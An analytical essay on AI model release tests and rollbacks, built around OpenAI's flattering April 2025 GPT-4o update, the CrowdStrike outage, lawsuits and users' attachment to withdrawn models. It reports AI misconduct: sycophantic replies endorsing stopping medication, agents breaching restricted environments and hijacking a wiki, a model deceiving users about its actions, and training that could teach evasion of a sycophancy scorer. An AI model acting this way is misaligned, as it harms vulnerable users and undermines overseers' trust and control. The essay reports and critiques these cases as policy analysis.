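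OpenAI may have repeated its mistake in another form. It also used a sycophancy score as a training reward, so a model could learn to avoid only the kinds of flattery the scorer detects. Independent tests suggest that the improvement is real. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* describes research by City University of New York and King's College London in which GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, also found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

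### Other causes of delay

Developers notice faults late for several reasons, and a remedy for one can be useless for another:

| Kind of fault | Would a larger sample help? | Would a longer stage help? |
|---|---|---|
| Users like it | No, unless the company measures the fault itself | Only if users tire of it |
| It is rare | Yes | Yes, because it adds data |
| It builds up over many conversations | Not much | Yes, if the company follows the same people |
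| It shows up outside the product | Not much | Only if reports arrive before the stage ends |

Severe distress is rare among ChatGPT users. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figure doesn't measure how many of them ChatGPT had harmed, since some would have been ill anyway. But OpenAI could not have noticed a rise in that figure in spring 2025, even a large one, because it wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material.

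Other effects take time to develop. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may turn to a chatbot more, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused the problems. Either way, it is dangerous to treat frequent use as a sign that a product is good for people. OpenAI later acknowledged that its safeguards could also weaken during a long conversation, which a test of single replies would miss.

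Some faults first come to light outside the product, when relatives, doctors or the owners of other websites notice the consequences. The first wrongful-death suit over GPT-4o, for example, came months after the conversations it concerned. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents involving its agents only after outsiders had made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages. A company can also know about a fault for months while its users don't. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials knew its agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki and chose not to disclose it.

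Developers can detect a fault much faster when it is an action they have forbidden and can log. In October 2026 OpenAI said that its monitoring had flagged one incident during training within 15 minutes, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. Nobody could time the discovery of flattery this way, because no single reply marks the point where ordinary encouragement becomes a fault.

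Fast detection is therefore a much stronger reason to loosen release tests for some faults than for others. A company can reasonably plan to notice within minutes or hours that an agent has left its assigned environment, but it should plan to take weeks to notice a change in a chatbot's manner unless it already measures that particular change.

### Two readings of the case

One can read the episode as a success for release and rollback. Users found a fault that the tests had missed. OpenAI recognised it three days after the rollout began, softened it the same night and removed the faulty version by about Tuesday. OpenAI concluded that its evaluations won't catch everything, and that real-world use helps it find subtle problems such as changes in tone.

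The other reading is that OpenAI should never have launched the update. Some of its testers had noticed something was wrong, and the company had time to find out what. OpenAI accepts this too, calling the launch "the wrong call" and writing that the testers had picked up on a blind spot in its other measures.

The second reading seems the better guide to how strict release tests should be. The small first stage did not catch the fault, and OpenAI went ahead because of the A/B test results. The company recognised the problem only once everyone had the update and people could mock its answers in public. By the time of the rollback, far more people had been exposed to the fault than would be under the staged rollout described in the case for looser tests.

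The reversal was fast partly because the fault was so ridiculous. GG had a milder version of the fault, caused no comparable outcry, and came back as the default. If HH had been slightly less flattering, it might have stayed in use for months.

A reasonable objection is that this is hindsight. Testers may often feel that an update is slightly off, and if most of these doubts are wrong, a company that blocked a launch for each one would hold back many good updates. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers raise such doubts or how often the doubts are right.

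But instead of launching or cancelling the update, a company can hold it for a week while someone turns the vague complaint into a test. If testers had objected to half of GPT-4o's five major updates, waiting a week each time would have added two and a half weeks of delay in total. For the April update, testers could have asked the model for feedback on some deliberately bad business ideas and compared its replies with the old version's.

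### What OpenAI promised, and what it has done since

OpenAI made its main promises on 2 May 2025. It said it would formally approve the model's behaviour before each launch and treat faults such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block it. It would give more weight to testing by hand, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and add sycophancy to the evaluations used for deployment. It would also announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

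OpenAI made the last promise because it had misjudged the size of the change. It had expected the April update to be fairly subtle, so it did little to announce it beyond Altman's post, and its release notes gave too little detail. It concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". This weakens the case for any policy that tests minor updates less strictly, because OpenAI had wrongly classed this one as minor.

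OpenAI has begun to measure sycophancy, as the GPT-5 results show, but left it out of its later study of deployment simulation.

The best evidence that a fault in behaviour can now block a launch is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to call off the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was more deceptive, in that it wasn't always honest with users about what it had done. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cited Astra as an example of a model the company had held back, and stated that a model must now pass a safety review before each new stage.

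Deception is one of the faults OpenAI had named in 2025, so this fits the promise well. But GPT-6.1 Astra was an advanced model meant to carry out long tasks on its own, and OpenAI was under heavy pressure after its agents had broken into another company's systems that summer. This case therefore doesn't show that OpenAI would now hold back a routine chat update because testers disliked its tone, the situation it faced in April 2025.

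OpenAI still releases models despite measured declines on some tests. GPT-5's main chat model scored significantly lower than GPT-4o on two kinds of prohibited content. OpenAI's researchers judged the failures in one of them to be of low severity, and the company promised improvements after launch. According to OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.5 Instant scored lower than the previous production model on hard prompts about gore (0.703, down from 0.867) and sexual content (0.806, down from 0.857). Neither case breaks the 2025 promise, which concerned other kinds of fault, and scores on deliberately hard prompts can be a poor guide to ordinary use.

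OpenAI has done at least part of what it promised on communication. Its *Deployment safety* page lists separate documents for incremental updates, including one for a change to GPT-6 Luna on 29 October 2026. But the documents can come late. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) appeared on 27 October 2025, more than three weeks after the update it covers, which was meant to improve ChatGPT's replies to people in distress. OpenAI says the update reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%.

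It is hardest to tell whether OpenAI kept the promise in its first post to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, because outsiders can't check the weights of its reward signals. Its known incentives are not very reassuring. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

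OpenAI had also promised users more control over ChatGPT's manner, and by then they could choose among several personalities. That month Altman announced a version that would behave more like GPT-4o, which some users missed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes this as part of a wider trend, as more AI companies seemed to be making their chatbots warmer again that autumn. A friendlier model isn't necessarily sycophantic, but a company that makes its model friendlier while trying to increase daily use needs a measure of sycophancy that doesn't depend on whether people come back.

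An outside check on the tests themselves began only in late 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment evaluations for gaps. A similar review in 2025 might have identified the missing sycophancy test. The same week, California sued OpenAI, alleging that its culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has ruled on that claim, and Transluce has not yet reported its findings.

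## Harms that a rollback does not undo

When OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, people's next messages went to an older version. But they had already read the update's replies, and some may have acted on them. A rollback restores the earlier software, but it doesn't return people and systems to roughly the condition they would have been in without the fault. The case for looser release tests rests on the assumption that restoring the software is enough.

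### CrowdStrike, July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike makes the Falcon sensor, which runs on customers' own computers and watches for attacks. On 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike sent Windows machines a small configuration file meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques. According to its *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the sensor expected 20 input fields but the file supplied 21, so the sensor read out-of-bounds memory and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike reverted the file at 05:27, 78 minutes after sending it, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

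Computers that came online after 05:27 were unaffected, but many of those that had already crashed kept crashing. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* offered a workaround for machines that could not stay online long enough to receive the corrected file. Someone had to apply the workaround by hand on each computer unless the organisation's administrators could automate the job, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. In *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines, and said it had sent hundreds of engineers and experts to help customers restore service.

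| Time since release | State of the repair |
|---|---|
| 78 minutes | CrowdStrike has withdrawn the file |
| 3 days | Automated repair begins |
| Almost 6 days | More than 97% of Windows sensors are online |
| Almost 11 days | About 99% are online, within the usual weekly variation |

Getting back to 99% took about 200 times as long as withdrawing the file. The percentages include sensors that never crashed, so they make the recovery look better than it was for those affected. Well above 3% of the crashed machines may still have been down on the sixth day.

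Exposure, the measure used so far for the harm a fault can do, would badly understate the harm from this incident. CrowdStrike reverted the faulty file after 78 minutes, so the exposure across 8.5 million machines was at most about 460,000 machine-days. If the average machine then took two days to repair (an invented figure), the owners lost 17 million machine-days. That total leaves out the grounded flights and the disruption to banks and hospitals described in ABC News' *Crowdstrike blames update for letting bad data slip through*. Repairing an airline's computers would not undo some of this harm, such as a traveller missing a funeral.

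CrowdStrike had released this kind of update with fewer safeguards than others. It tested new versions of the sensor itself extensively, then released them to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It released the configuration files faster so that the sensor could respond to new threats. For the July file, CrowdStrike relied on a stress test from March, the success of four earlier files of the same type, and an automated validator that had a bug.

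A staged rollout would have limited the damage, because a crashed computer is obvious. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the 8.5 million machines that crashed and waited 78 minutes, about 85,000 would have crashed. Their owners would still have had to repair them. CrowdStrike later promised to introduce staged deployment for these files.

A hosted chatbot is easier to revert than CrowdStrike's update was, because a bad reply doesn't stop the user's next message from reaching the restored version. But the harm may be harder to repair. CrowdStrike could track its recovery by counting how many sensors were back online, while a chatbot developer can't tell from its servers who left a partner or stopped taking a medicine because of something the model wrote.

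### Who can repair what

| Effect | What people can still repair | Who has to do it |
|---|---|---|
| A decision someone acted on | A purchase or a resignation, if they reconsider soon enough | The user, who first has to learn that the advice was bad |
| Worsened mental illness | Often a good deal, with treatment and time | Doctors, relatives and the user |
| Leaked information | Passwords and keys, by replacing them | Whoever the information belongs to |
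| An agent's actions on someone else's system | Deleted or altered files, if backups exist | The system's owner, with the developer's logs |
| Copied outputs | The original, and any copies people can find | Everyone who holds a copy |
| Lost trust | Some of it, slowly | The developer, if users are willing to return |

In most of these cases the developer can't repair the harm, but it can tell the people affected so they can try to repair it themselves. It has to tell them quickly if they made a decision with the model's encouragement. Someone who resigned from a job because a chatbot encouraged them to might get it back that week, but probably not once a replacement has started.

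It is unclear how much OpenAI did in April 2025 to warn users who had received harmful replies. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former technology officials at US agencies, lists as an open question how OpenAI told these users about the replies. In its longer post-mortem, OpenAI promised to change its approvals, tests and release notes, but did not promise to contact these users.

OpenAI could have used an AI grader to search conversations from the affected days and added a warning wherever the model had endorsed stopping a treatment or cutting off family. Some users would have objected to the search, and some warnings would have gone to the wrong people. OpenAI could have avoided both problems by using an app notice to ask all users to reconsider important advice from those days. However, a warning inside the conversation could also influence the restored model, whose input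 includes the earlier replies when a user resumes an old chat.

A rollback may help someone in a mental health crisis by ending the chatbot's encouragement, but it doesn't treat them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that some ChatGPT users were caught up in conversations with this kind of encouragement for a few hours and others for weeks or months. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* describes a man whose delusion lifted after he asked ChatGPT follow-up questions. Recovery can be quick, but a developer shouldn't assume it will be.

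Whether a leak can be repaired depends on what leaked. The owner of a password can change it within minutes, but nobody can make a medical history secret again once strangers have read it. Similarly, a backup can restore files that an agent deleted but can't unsend an email the agent sent. The owner of a compromised system also can't start repairs until they know about the intrusion, so a developer that keeps quiet, as OpenAI reportedly did about the hijacked German wiki, prolongs the damage.

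Copied outputs are easy to overlook because they look like finished work. When Anthropic fixed Claude Code in spring 2026, the fix did not change the code that the tool had written in customers' programs over the preceding weeks, so customers would have to review that code themselves. Similarly, after OpenAI withdrew a public post by its long-running model, the training method in the post stayed in use.

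A loss of trust is less clearly a harm. VentureBeat (2025) includes a post by an X user who wrote that his nontechnical sister was finding it hard to trust ChatGPT after the update. If she had trusted it too much before, she may be better off. The loss is more serious if people stop believing accurate warnings from a later, better version.

### What the withdrawn update wrote

The best-known reply from the April update was to a user who wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and left their family, believing the family was responsible for radio signals coming through the walls. ChatGPT congratulated the user on taking control of their life and added, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

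VentureBeat, which printed the whole exchange, makes clear that this reply was to an example prompt by an account that posts critical commentary on AI. Georgetown Law describes it as a reply to a user who claimed to have stopped medication, but no known patient was involved. The reply is good evidence of what the update would write to someone with symptoms of psychosis, but it does not show that anyone came to harm.

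The same is true of several other replies. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and it supplied them. Another user presented a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick, which ChatGPT called genius and, by the user's account, recommended putting $30,000 into. Someone with a slightly more plausible plan and $30,000 in savings could have received much the same encouragement.

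One report that comes closer to a real decision is from a Reddit user, quoted by VentureBeat, whose friend was asking ChatGPT about relationship problems. The user wrote that ChatGPT had previously given the friend good advice but now agreed with every negative thought and said the couple should break up. The account is second-hand, and it is unclear whether they did or whether breaking up would have been a mistake.

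The replies are well documented, and they fit OpenAI's admission that the update validated doubts and urged impulsive actions. It is unknown how many people acted on such replies, and OpenAI has published no estimate. The lack of a confirmed injury is only weak evidence that nobody was harmed. If one in a million of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had made a seriously harmful decision because of the update, that would be 500 people around the world, many of whom would never connect the decision with a software release.

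### Lawsuits over other versions

Several families have sued OpenAI over deaths that followed long conversations with ChatGPT. It is tempting to read these cases as the human cost of the April update, but the dates don't fit:

| Person and date of filing | Conversations at issue | Product | Relation to the April 2025 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine, 16 (August 2025) | Several months, until his death on 11 April 2025 | GPT-4o | He died about two weeks before its rollout |
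| Bowen Wan, 31 (October 2026) | A medication plan from January 2026; she died on 12 February | GPT-4o | About nine months after its withdrawal |
| Mathias Habib, 15 (October 2026) | January to April 2026 | ChatGPT | About nine months or more after its withdrawal |

Raine's parents allege that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him information about methods, as Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in Teen's Suicide* (2025) reports. OpenAI denies responsibility and, in a filing quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, attributed the harm at least partly to Raine's misuse of the product.

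The Wan case resembles the medication reply most closely. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* summarises the complaint by the patient's parents, who allege that GPT-4o drew up a plan to take her off her epilepsy drug in about 25 days and urged her to hide it from her doctors. The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 of her messages and found that she expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times, according to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o’s alleged role in woman’s death* (2026). OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent help. OpenAI had not yet answered in court when IBTimes UK reported the suit, and no court has tested the claims.

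The family of Mathias Habib, who died at 15, alleges that ChatGPT steered him from questions about Stoicism towards nihilism and reinforced harmful ideas about death. The family also says that nobody alerted his parents when he asked about ending his life (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026). Lawyers filed two more suits around the same time for people who say that several months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis (IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*, 2026, covers all three suits).

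Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The cases span several versions, and a count by journalists can't show how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

Most of the people in the lawsuits had used ChatGPT for months. If that is typical of severe harm, it supports rapid rollback, because people cannot use an update for months if it is withdrawn after a week. How much this helps them depends on what they use afterwards.

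If the families win, OpenAI will presumably have to pay damages. That would compensate them and give the company a reason to be more careful, but it would not repair the loss. In the Wan case, the claim came more than eight months after the death.

### The version users go back to

The GPT-4o version that OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, had a milder form of the fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was the late March version, but *The User Is Always… a Genius!* says OpenAI restored a version from November 2024. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's account seems more reliable because they interviewed OpenAI employees and OpenAI itself wrote that it had gone back to the "previous" version.

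A rollback undoes only what the update changed, so faults in the old version remain. GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until GPT-5 replaced it in August, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT acted as an echo chamber for some people throughout that spring and summer. A mild fault that lasts months can do more damage than a severe one that lasts days. In an invented example, a product has 100 million users, among whom the update causes 10 serious harms a day and the old version causes 4. The update causes 50 harms before the company reverts it after five days. The restored version causes 400 over the next 100 days.

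An old version can also lack newer safety fixes. OpenAI says its October 2025 update cut unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65% to 80%. If that update had turned out to have an unrelated fault, a rollback would have made those replies about three to five times as common, and the company would have had to choose which fault to leave in place. Going back isn't necessarily safer in other respects either. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* reports that a woman complained to the US Federal Trade Commission in March, before the April update, that ChatGPT had told her son to stop taking his medication.

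A company that counts on rollback should therefore run the update's safety tests on the version it would return to before launch, while it still has time to prepare a better fallback. It could also keep some safeguards outside the model, such as a separate filter for dangerous medical advice, so that they stay in place whichever version is running. It would need to test the filter with both versions.

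### When waiting has a value of its own

Economists use the term quasi-option value for the gain from delaying an irreversible decision until one knows more. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) helped introduce the idea. *Quasi-option value*, from an OECD handbook, explains it with a forest that people can preserve or clear for farming. If they clear it now, they can't preserve it later, whereas if they wait, they can still do either and may learn how valuable the forest is. A decision-maker who compares only clearing it now with preserving it forever ignores the value of that flexibility. The argument holds even for someone who is not averse to risk.

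The same reasoning applies to a model update. Suppose there are two periods, and the update brings a benefit of 10 in each period that people use it. It also has a 20% chance of containing a fault that does 40 of damage per period, for a net loss of 30 per period. If the company waits, tests during the first period will reveal any fault, and the company can release the update in the second period only if it is sound. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 10 = 8.

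| What happens if the company releases now | Expected value of releasing now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| It can never reverse the release | 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60 = 4 | 8 |
| It reverts a faulty update after one period, and all harm ends | 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 30 = 10 | 8 |
| It reverts after one period, but a quarter of the damage continues | 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 40 = 8 | 8 |

If the release is irreversible, waiting is worth 8, releasing now is worth 4 and never releasing is worth 0. A simple comparison of releasing now with never releasing therefore favours releasing now, but it leaves out the quasi-option value of 4, which is the difference between waiting and releasing now. If a rollback ends all the harm, the company does better to release now, because it gets two periods of benefit from a sound update and suffers only one period of loss from a faulty one. This is the strongest form of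 the argument for looser release tests, and it is sound on those assumptions.

The bottom row better matches a chatbot developer's situation. If a quarter of the damage continues after the rollback, trying the update is no better than waiting, and if more continues, the company should wait. The OECD notes that irreversibility is a matter of degree even for forests, since people can replant a cleared forest but the new one will be different. A company therefore has to estimate how much of the harm would persist. It also has to notice the fault by the end of the first period, or it will get the bad result in the top row even though it could have reverted the update.

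Waiting has this value only if the company learns something. In the irreversible case, if the tests could not detect any faults and the company released the update one period later anyway, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, less than the 4 from releasing at once. If the tests caught half of all faults, waiting would be worth 5.

The importance of quasi-option value is easy to overstate. The OECD found few studies that measure it in practice. In one study of Costa Rican forests, it justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right. Similarly, when deciding on an AI update, a company that badly underestimates the harm from a bad reply probably makes a larger mistake than one that leaves out the value of waiting.

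### The harm done by delay

Supporters of looser release tests can reply that waiting also does irreversible harm, since an update that responds better to suicidal people can't help someone who died while the company was still testing it. The OECD makes a similar point about climate policy: money spent on controlling emissions may be impossible to recover, but the warming that builds up while governments wait for better science is irreversible too.

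More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK, so even a slight improvement could prevent a lot of harm. GPT-5 may be an example. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared it with GPT-4o, GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice better suited to the particular condition.

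But the strength of the reply depends on numbers that developers rarely have. Suppose an update prevents one serious harm a week for every 10 million people who ask about health. With 300 million such people, a two-week delay allows 60 serious harms that the update would have prevented. Suppose also that the looser test adds a 4% chance of releasing a fault, and that the fault causes one serious harm a week per million people. The looser test then adds an expected 12 harms for each week of full release, so it is better unless the fault would go unnoticed for more than five weeks. If the update prevents only a tenth as much harm, that limit falls to three and a half days.

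To make the reply convincing, a company would have to show that the update improves outcomes for people, ideally by following users of both versions. OpenAI's figure for its October 2025 update is based on unsatisfactory replies, which is useful evidence but doesn't measure how many people were harmed less. The company would also have to show that the stricter test causes the delay, since a two-week test adds no delay if the servers won't be ready for a month. And it would have to estimate the harm the test might prevent, including harm that continues after a rollback.

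The April 2025 update would have failed this test, since nothing in OpenAI's description of the update's purpose suggests that a week's delay would have led to deaths. CrowdStrike had a better reason to release quickly, because attackers can strike its customers while an update is delayed. But its fault was so obvious that a first stage lasting an hour or two would have revealed it.

When an update contains an urgent safety fix, the company can often release the fix first. A new filter or a change to how the model handles medication questions is easier to test than an update that also alters the model's personality and memory. Even a small fix can have side effects, as Anthropic's one-line prompt change did, so it still needs its own tests and staged rollout. But people at risk would get the fix sooner, and the rest of the update could wait for the stricter test.

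## When users are attached to the version being withdrawn

A rollback can also harm people who have come to depend on the version it takes away. This harm is part of *c*, the cost of reverting, in the inequality set out earlier. It is small when a fault annoys people, since someone whose chatbot has been writing broken code will be glad to have the old version back. But someone who has enjoyed a chatbot's praise every evening may feel that the company has replaced a friend with a stranger. Developers also tend to be slow to notice faults that people enjoy, which gives users more time to become attached.

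### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5, made it the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Within hours, thousands of people were posting petitions and complaints, many under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days as an option for paying subscribers.

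OpenAI (2026) later said that some of these subscribers had needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas to the new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes the same style as complacent and people-pleasing.

In late September, soon after OpenAI restored GPT-4o, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, confirmed that the system could switch models during a conversation about sensitive or emotional topics, whichever model the user had chosen. People could still select GPT-4o, but they could no longer count on it in the conversations where some of them valued it most.

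On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that its newer models had become warmer and easier to customise, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI didn't say which users it had counted. If it counted all of the roughly 800 million weekly users implied by its autumn 2025 estimates, about 800,000 people still chose GPT-4o each day. The figure is also a poor guide to how many free users would have chosen GPT-4o, because they no longer had the option.

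OpenAI was still changing the replacement model during the two weeks' notice. According to its *Model Release Notes*, it altered the response style of GPT-5.2 Instant on 10 February, three days before the retirement.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o to make way for a new model, not to roll back an update. But every update withdraws the version before it, so releases as well as rollbacks can upset users who are attached to the version they lose. A company that releases an update and then reverts it also makes people adjust twice.

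The return of GPT-4o in August was closer to a rollback. By OpenAI's measurements, subscribers who switched back got a model about four times as sycophantic as GPT-5. The ability to revert doesn't always improve safety, because users can also press a company to bring back a fault.

### What people wrote under #keep4o

The most careful study of the August protest is by Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*. Lai collected every public English-language post on X with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025, apart from advertisements and duplicates. This gave 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Two researchers read all of them and developed ten codes for the ways in which people depended on the model. Each researcher then applied the codes independently, and the final counts include a code only where both had assigned it. One post could have several codes. These are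 five of the ten:

| What the post expresses | Share of all posts |
|---|---|
| The model is more than a tool | 33.0% |
| The model is a companion | 22.5% |
| A one-sided emotional bond with the model | 21.9% |
| The model relieves loneliness | 7.4% |
| The model makes the user more productive | 3.7% |

Almost 59% of posts received none of the ten codes. Lai's summary puts "relational attachment" at about 27% of posts, which is hard to reconcile with the codebook because one code under that theme covers 33% by itself, so the figures for individual codes are safer to use.

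These percentages come from protest posts, so we can't use them to estimate how many ChatGPT users were attached to GPT-4o. Someone who preferred GPT-5, or hadn't noticed the change, had no reason to use a hashtag calling for the old model's return. The ten most active accounts wrote 28% of the posts. People on X also write for an audience, so they may have exaggerated their grief or anger, as Lai acknowledges.

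Lai also compared posts by how strongly they complained about losing the choice of model. Of the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of the posts with little or no such language. Language about grief and friendship showed no similar pattern. This suggests that letting people choose might reduce anger at a withdrawal more than sadness, but 31 posts are too few to rely on.

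Wu followed the same hashtag until the end of March 2026 and collected 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. An AI model, GPT-4o mini, did the coding. About 22,900 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each could have up to two:

- 37% cited trust or the continuity of a relationship;
- 31% cited the model's manner or the quality of its replies;
- 29% cited users' rights;
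- 28% said that nothing else was equivalent.

These results are provisional, because Wu has so far checked only the coding of reasons, on a sample of 200 posts.

Attachment wasn't the only reason users complained when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compares Japanese and English comments made after the launch. Some commenters wrote of losing a companion, while others found the new model worse at reasoning. A company that treats every complaint about a withdrawal as emotional dependence could miss a real decline in quality.

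Posting peaked around the final retirement in February, when, by OpenAI's count, hardly anyone still used the model. By then the protest had become an organised campaign, so the peak doesn't prove that more people were upset than in August. But a company can't assume that it can withdraw a rarely used version without protest.

### Distress after other changes

In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) listed 30 occasions since 2023 on which a company changed or ended an AI system that people used for companionship. They had enough Reddit data to analyse 19 of them. For each one, they estimated the trend in users' posts over the 90 days before the event and measured how far posts departed from that trend in the two weeks after it. They used three unrelated Reddit communities to allow for wider changes in mood.

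After an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10% and the odds that it expressed stress by 6%. The odds of suicidal expression rose by 11.5%, but the 95% interval runs from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. If 1% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, that rise would bring the share to about 1.11%. The increase was considerably larger when a company removed or heavily restricted something people used to maintain the relationship, such as a particular model or a form of conversation.

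These figures probably overstate the effect of a typical update, because Do and colleagues included only changes that cut off access altogether or provoked a documented negative reaction. The figures also describe communities rather than individuals, so they could rise just because distressed members posted more and contented ones posted less.

Other studies concern Replika, an AI companion app that removed erotic role-play in February 2023. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* found that the share of negative posts on Reddit stayed higher for nearly a month. In a survey soon afterwards, users who felt their companion had become someone else reported more mourning and worse mental health.

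*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) compares Replika's change with the switch to GPT-5 and reports that both led to a backlash, but that Replika users showed stronger signs of loss. When asked about losing various things, including other technologies, Replika users said they would mourn only a beloved pet more than their AI companion. Users of a general chatbot are probably less attached on average, though some become just as attached. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) found that about 17% of discussions in a Reddit community for people with AI partners were about model updates and loss.

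*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of people who had lost an AI companion or seen it change. Users often described separation distress, depressive symptoms and grief. But the studies show associations, so they can't establish how much of the distress the change caused. The evidence also doesn't establish that emotional dependency on an AI companion is a clinical disorder.

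### Does reverting get harder with time?

OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update after a few days, amid mockery of the update itself. When it withdrew GPT-4o after well over a year, the protest was strong enough to bring the model back. One could infer that reverting gets harder the longer people have had a version. This is plausible, but the two cases differ in several other ways:

| | April 2025 | August 2025 |
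|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI withdrew | One update to GPT-4o | GPT-4o itself |
| How long people had used it | A few days | Up to 15 months |
| What they got instead | An earlier GPT-4o they already knew | GPT-5, which was new to them |
| How OpenAI presented the change | As the repair of a fault | As an upgrade |

Any of these differences could explain people's reactions. Do and colleagues rate the April update as a low risk to users' relationships with the chatbot, because the same model and features remained available. They rate the August removal as a high risk. The April rollback also left people with GPT-4o. On this account, losing a recognisable model matters however long people have used it.

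The 451-day figure is also misleading because OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o during that time. Many people evidently stayed attached through those changes, although some users of AI partners complain of personality shifts under the same model name. If users accept gradual change more easily, a company might be able to remove a fault through several small updates when an abrupt withdrawal would cause an outcry, but part of the fault would remain for longer.

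Developers already return people to the old version after many A/B tests, so a developer could test the inference directly. It could randomly assign groups to keep a harmless update for either three days or two months, then compare how many people in each group complain, leave or show signs of distress when the update is withdrawn. Without such a test, nobody knows how quickly the harm from reverting grows with time.

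### A stricter gate or a better withdrawal

If reverting gets harder, one response is to make the release tests stricter. The case for looser tests depends on the company being able to revert whenever it finds a fault. When users enjoy the fault, reverting is easiest in the first few days, but that is also when the company is least likely to know that anything is wrong. By the time it has good evidence, users may be campaigning to keep the faulty version.

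*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. Companies therefore have reason to test for attachment before launch. They could at least check whether the updated model encourages people to think of it as irreplaceable, or responds badly when they ask what will happen to it.

The other response is to get better at withdrawing versions. Companies eventually retire even versions with no known faults, so they need to do this well however thoroughly they test before launch. In the 30 cases collected by Do and colleagues, companies gave adequate information beforehand in only 10, and practical help, such as a way to export conversations, in only 8. The odds that a post expressed loneliness rose about 49% more at the start where companies gave no practical help than where they did, although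 the interval is wide (7% to 108%).

Warning users in advance seems to help too. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited by Do and colleagues, people felt less loss when warned that an immersive conversation with an AI would end, especially if they were strongly attached. But an experimental conversation is very different from months of daily use, and two weeks' notice did not prevent the protest in February 2026.

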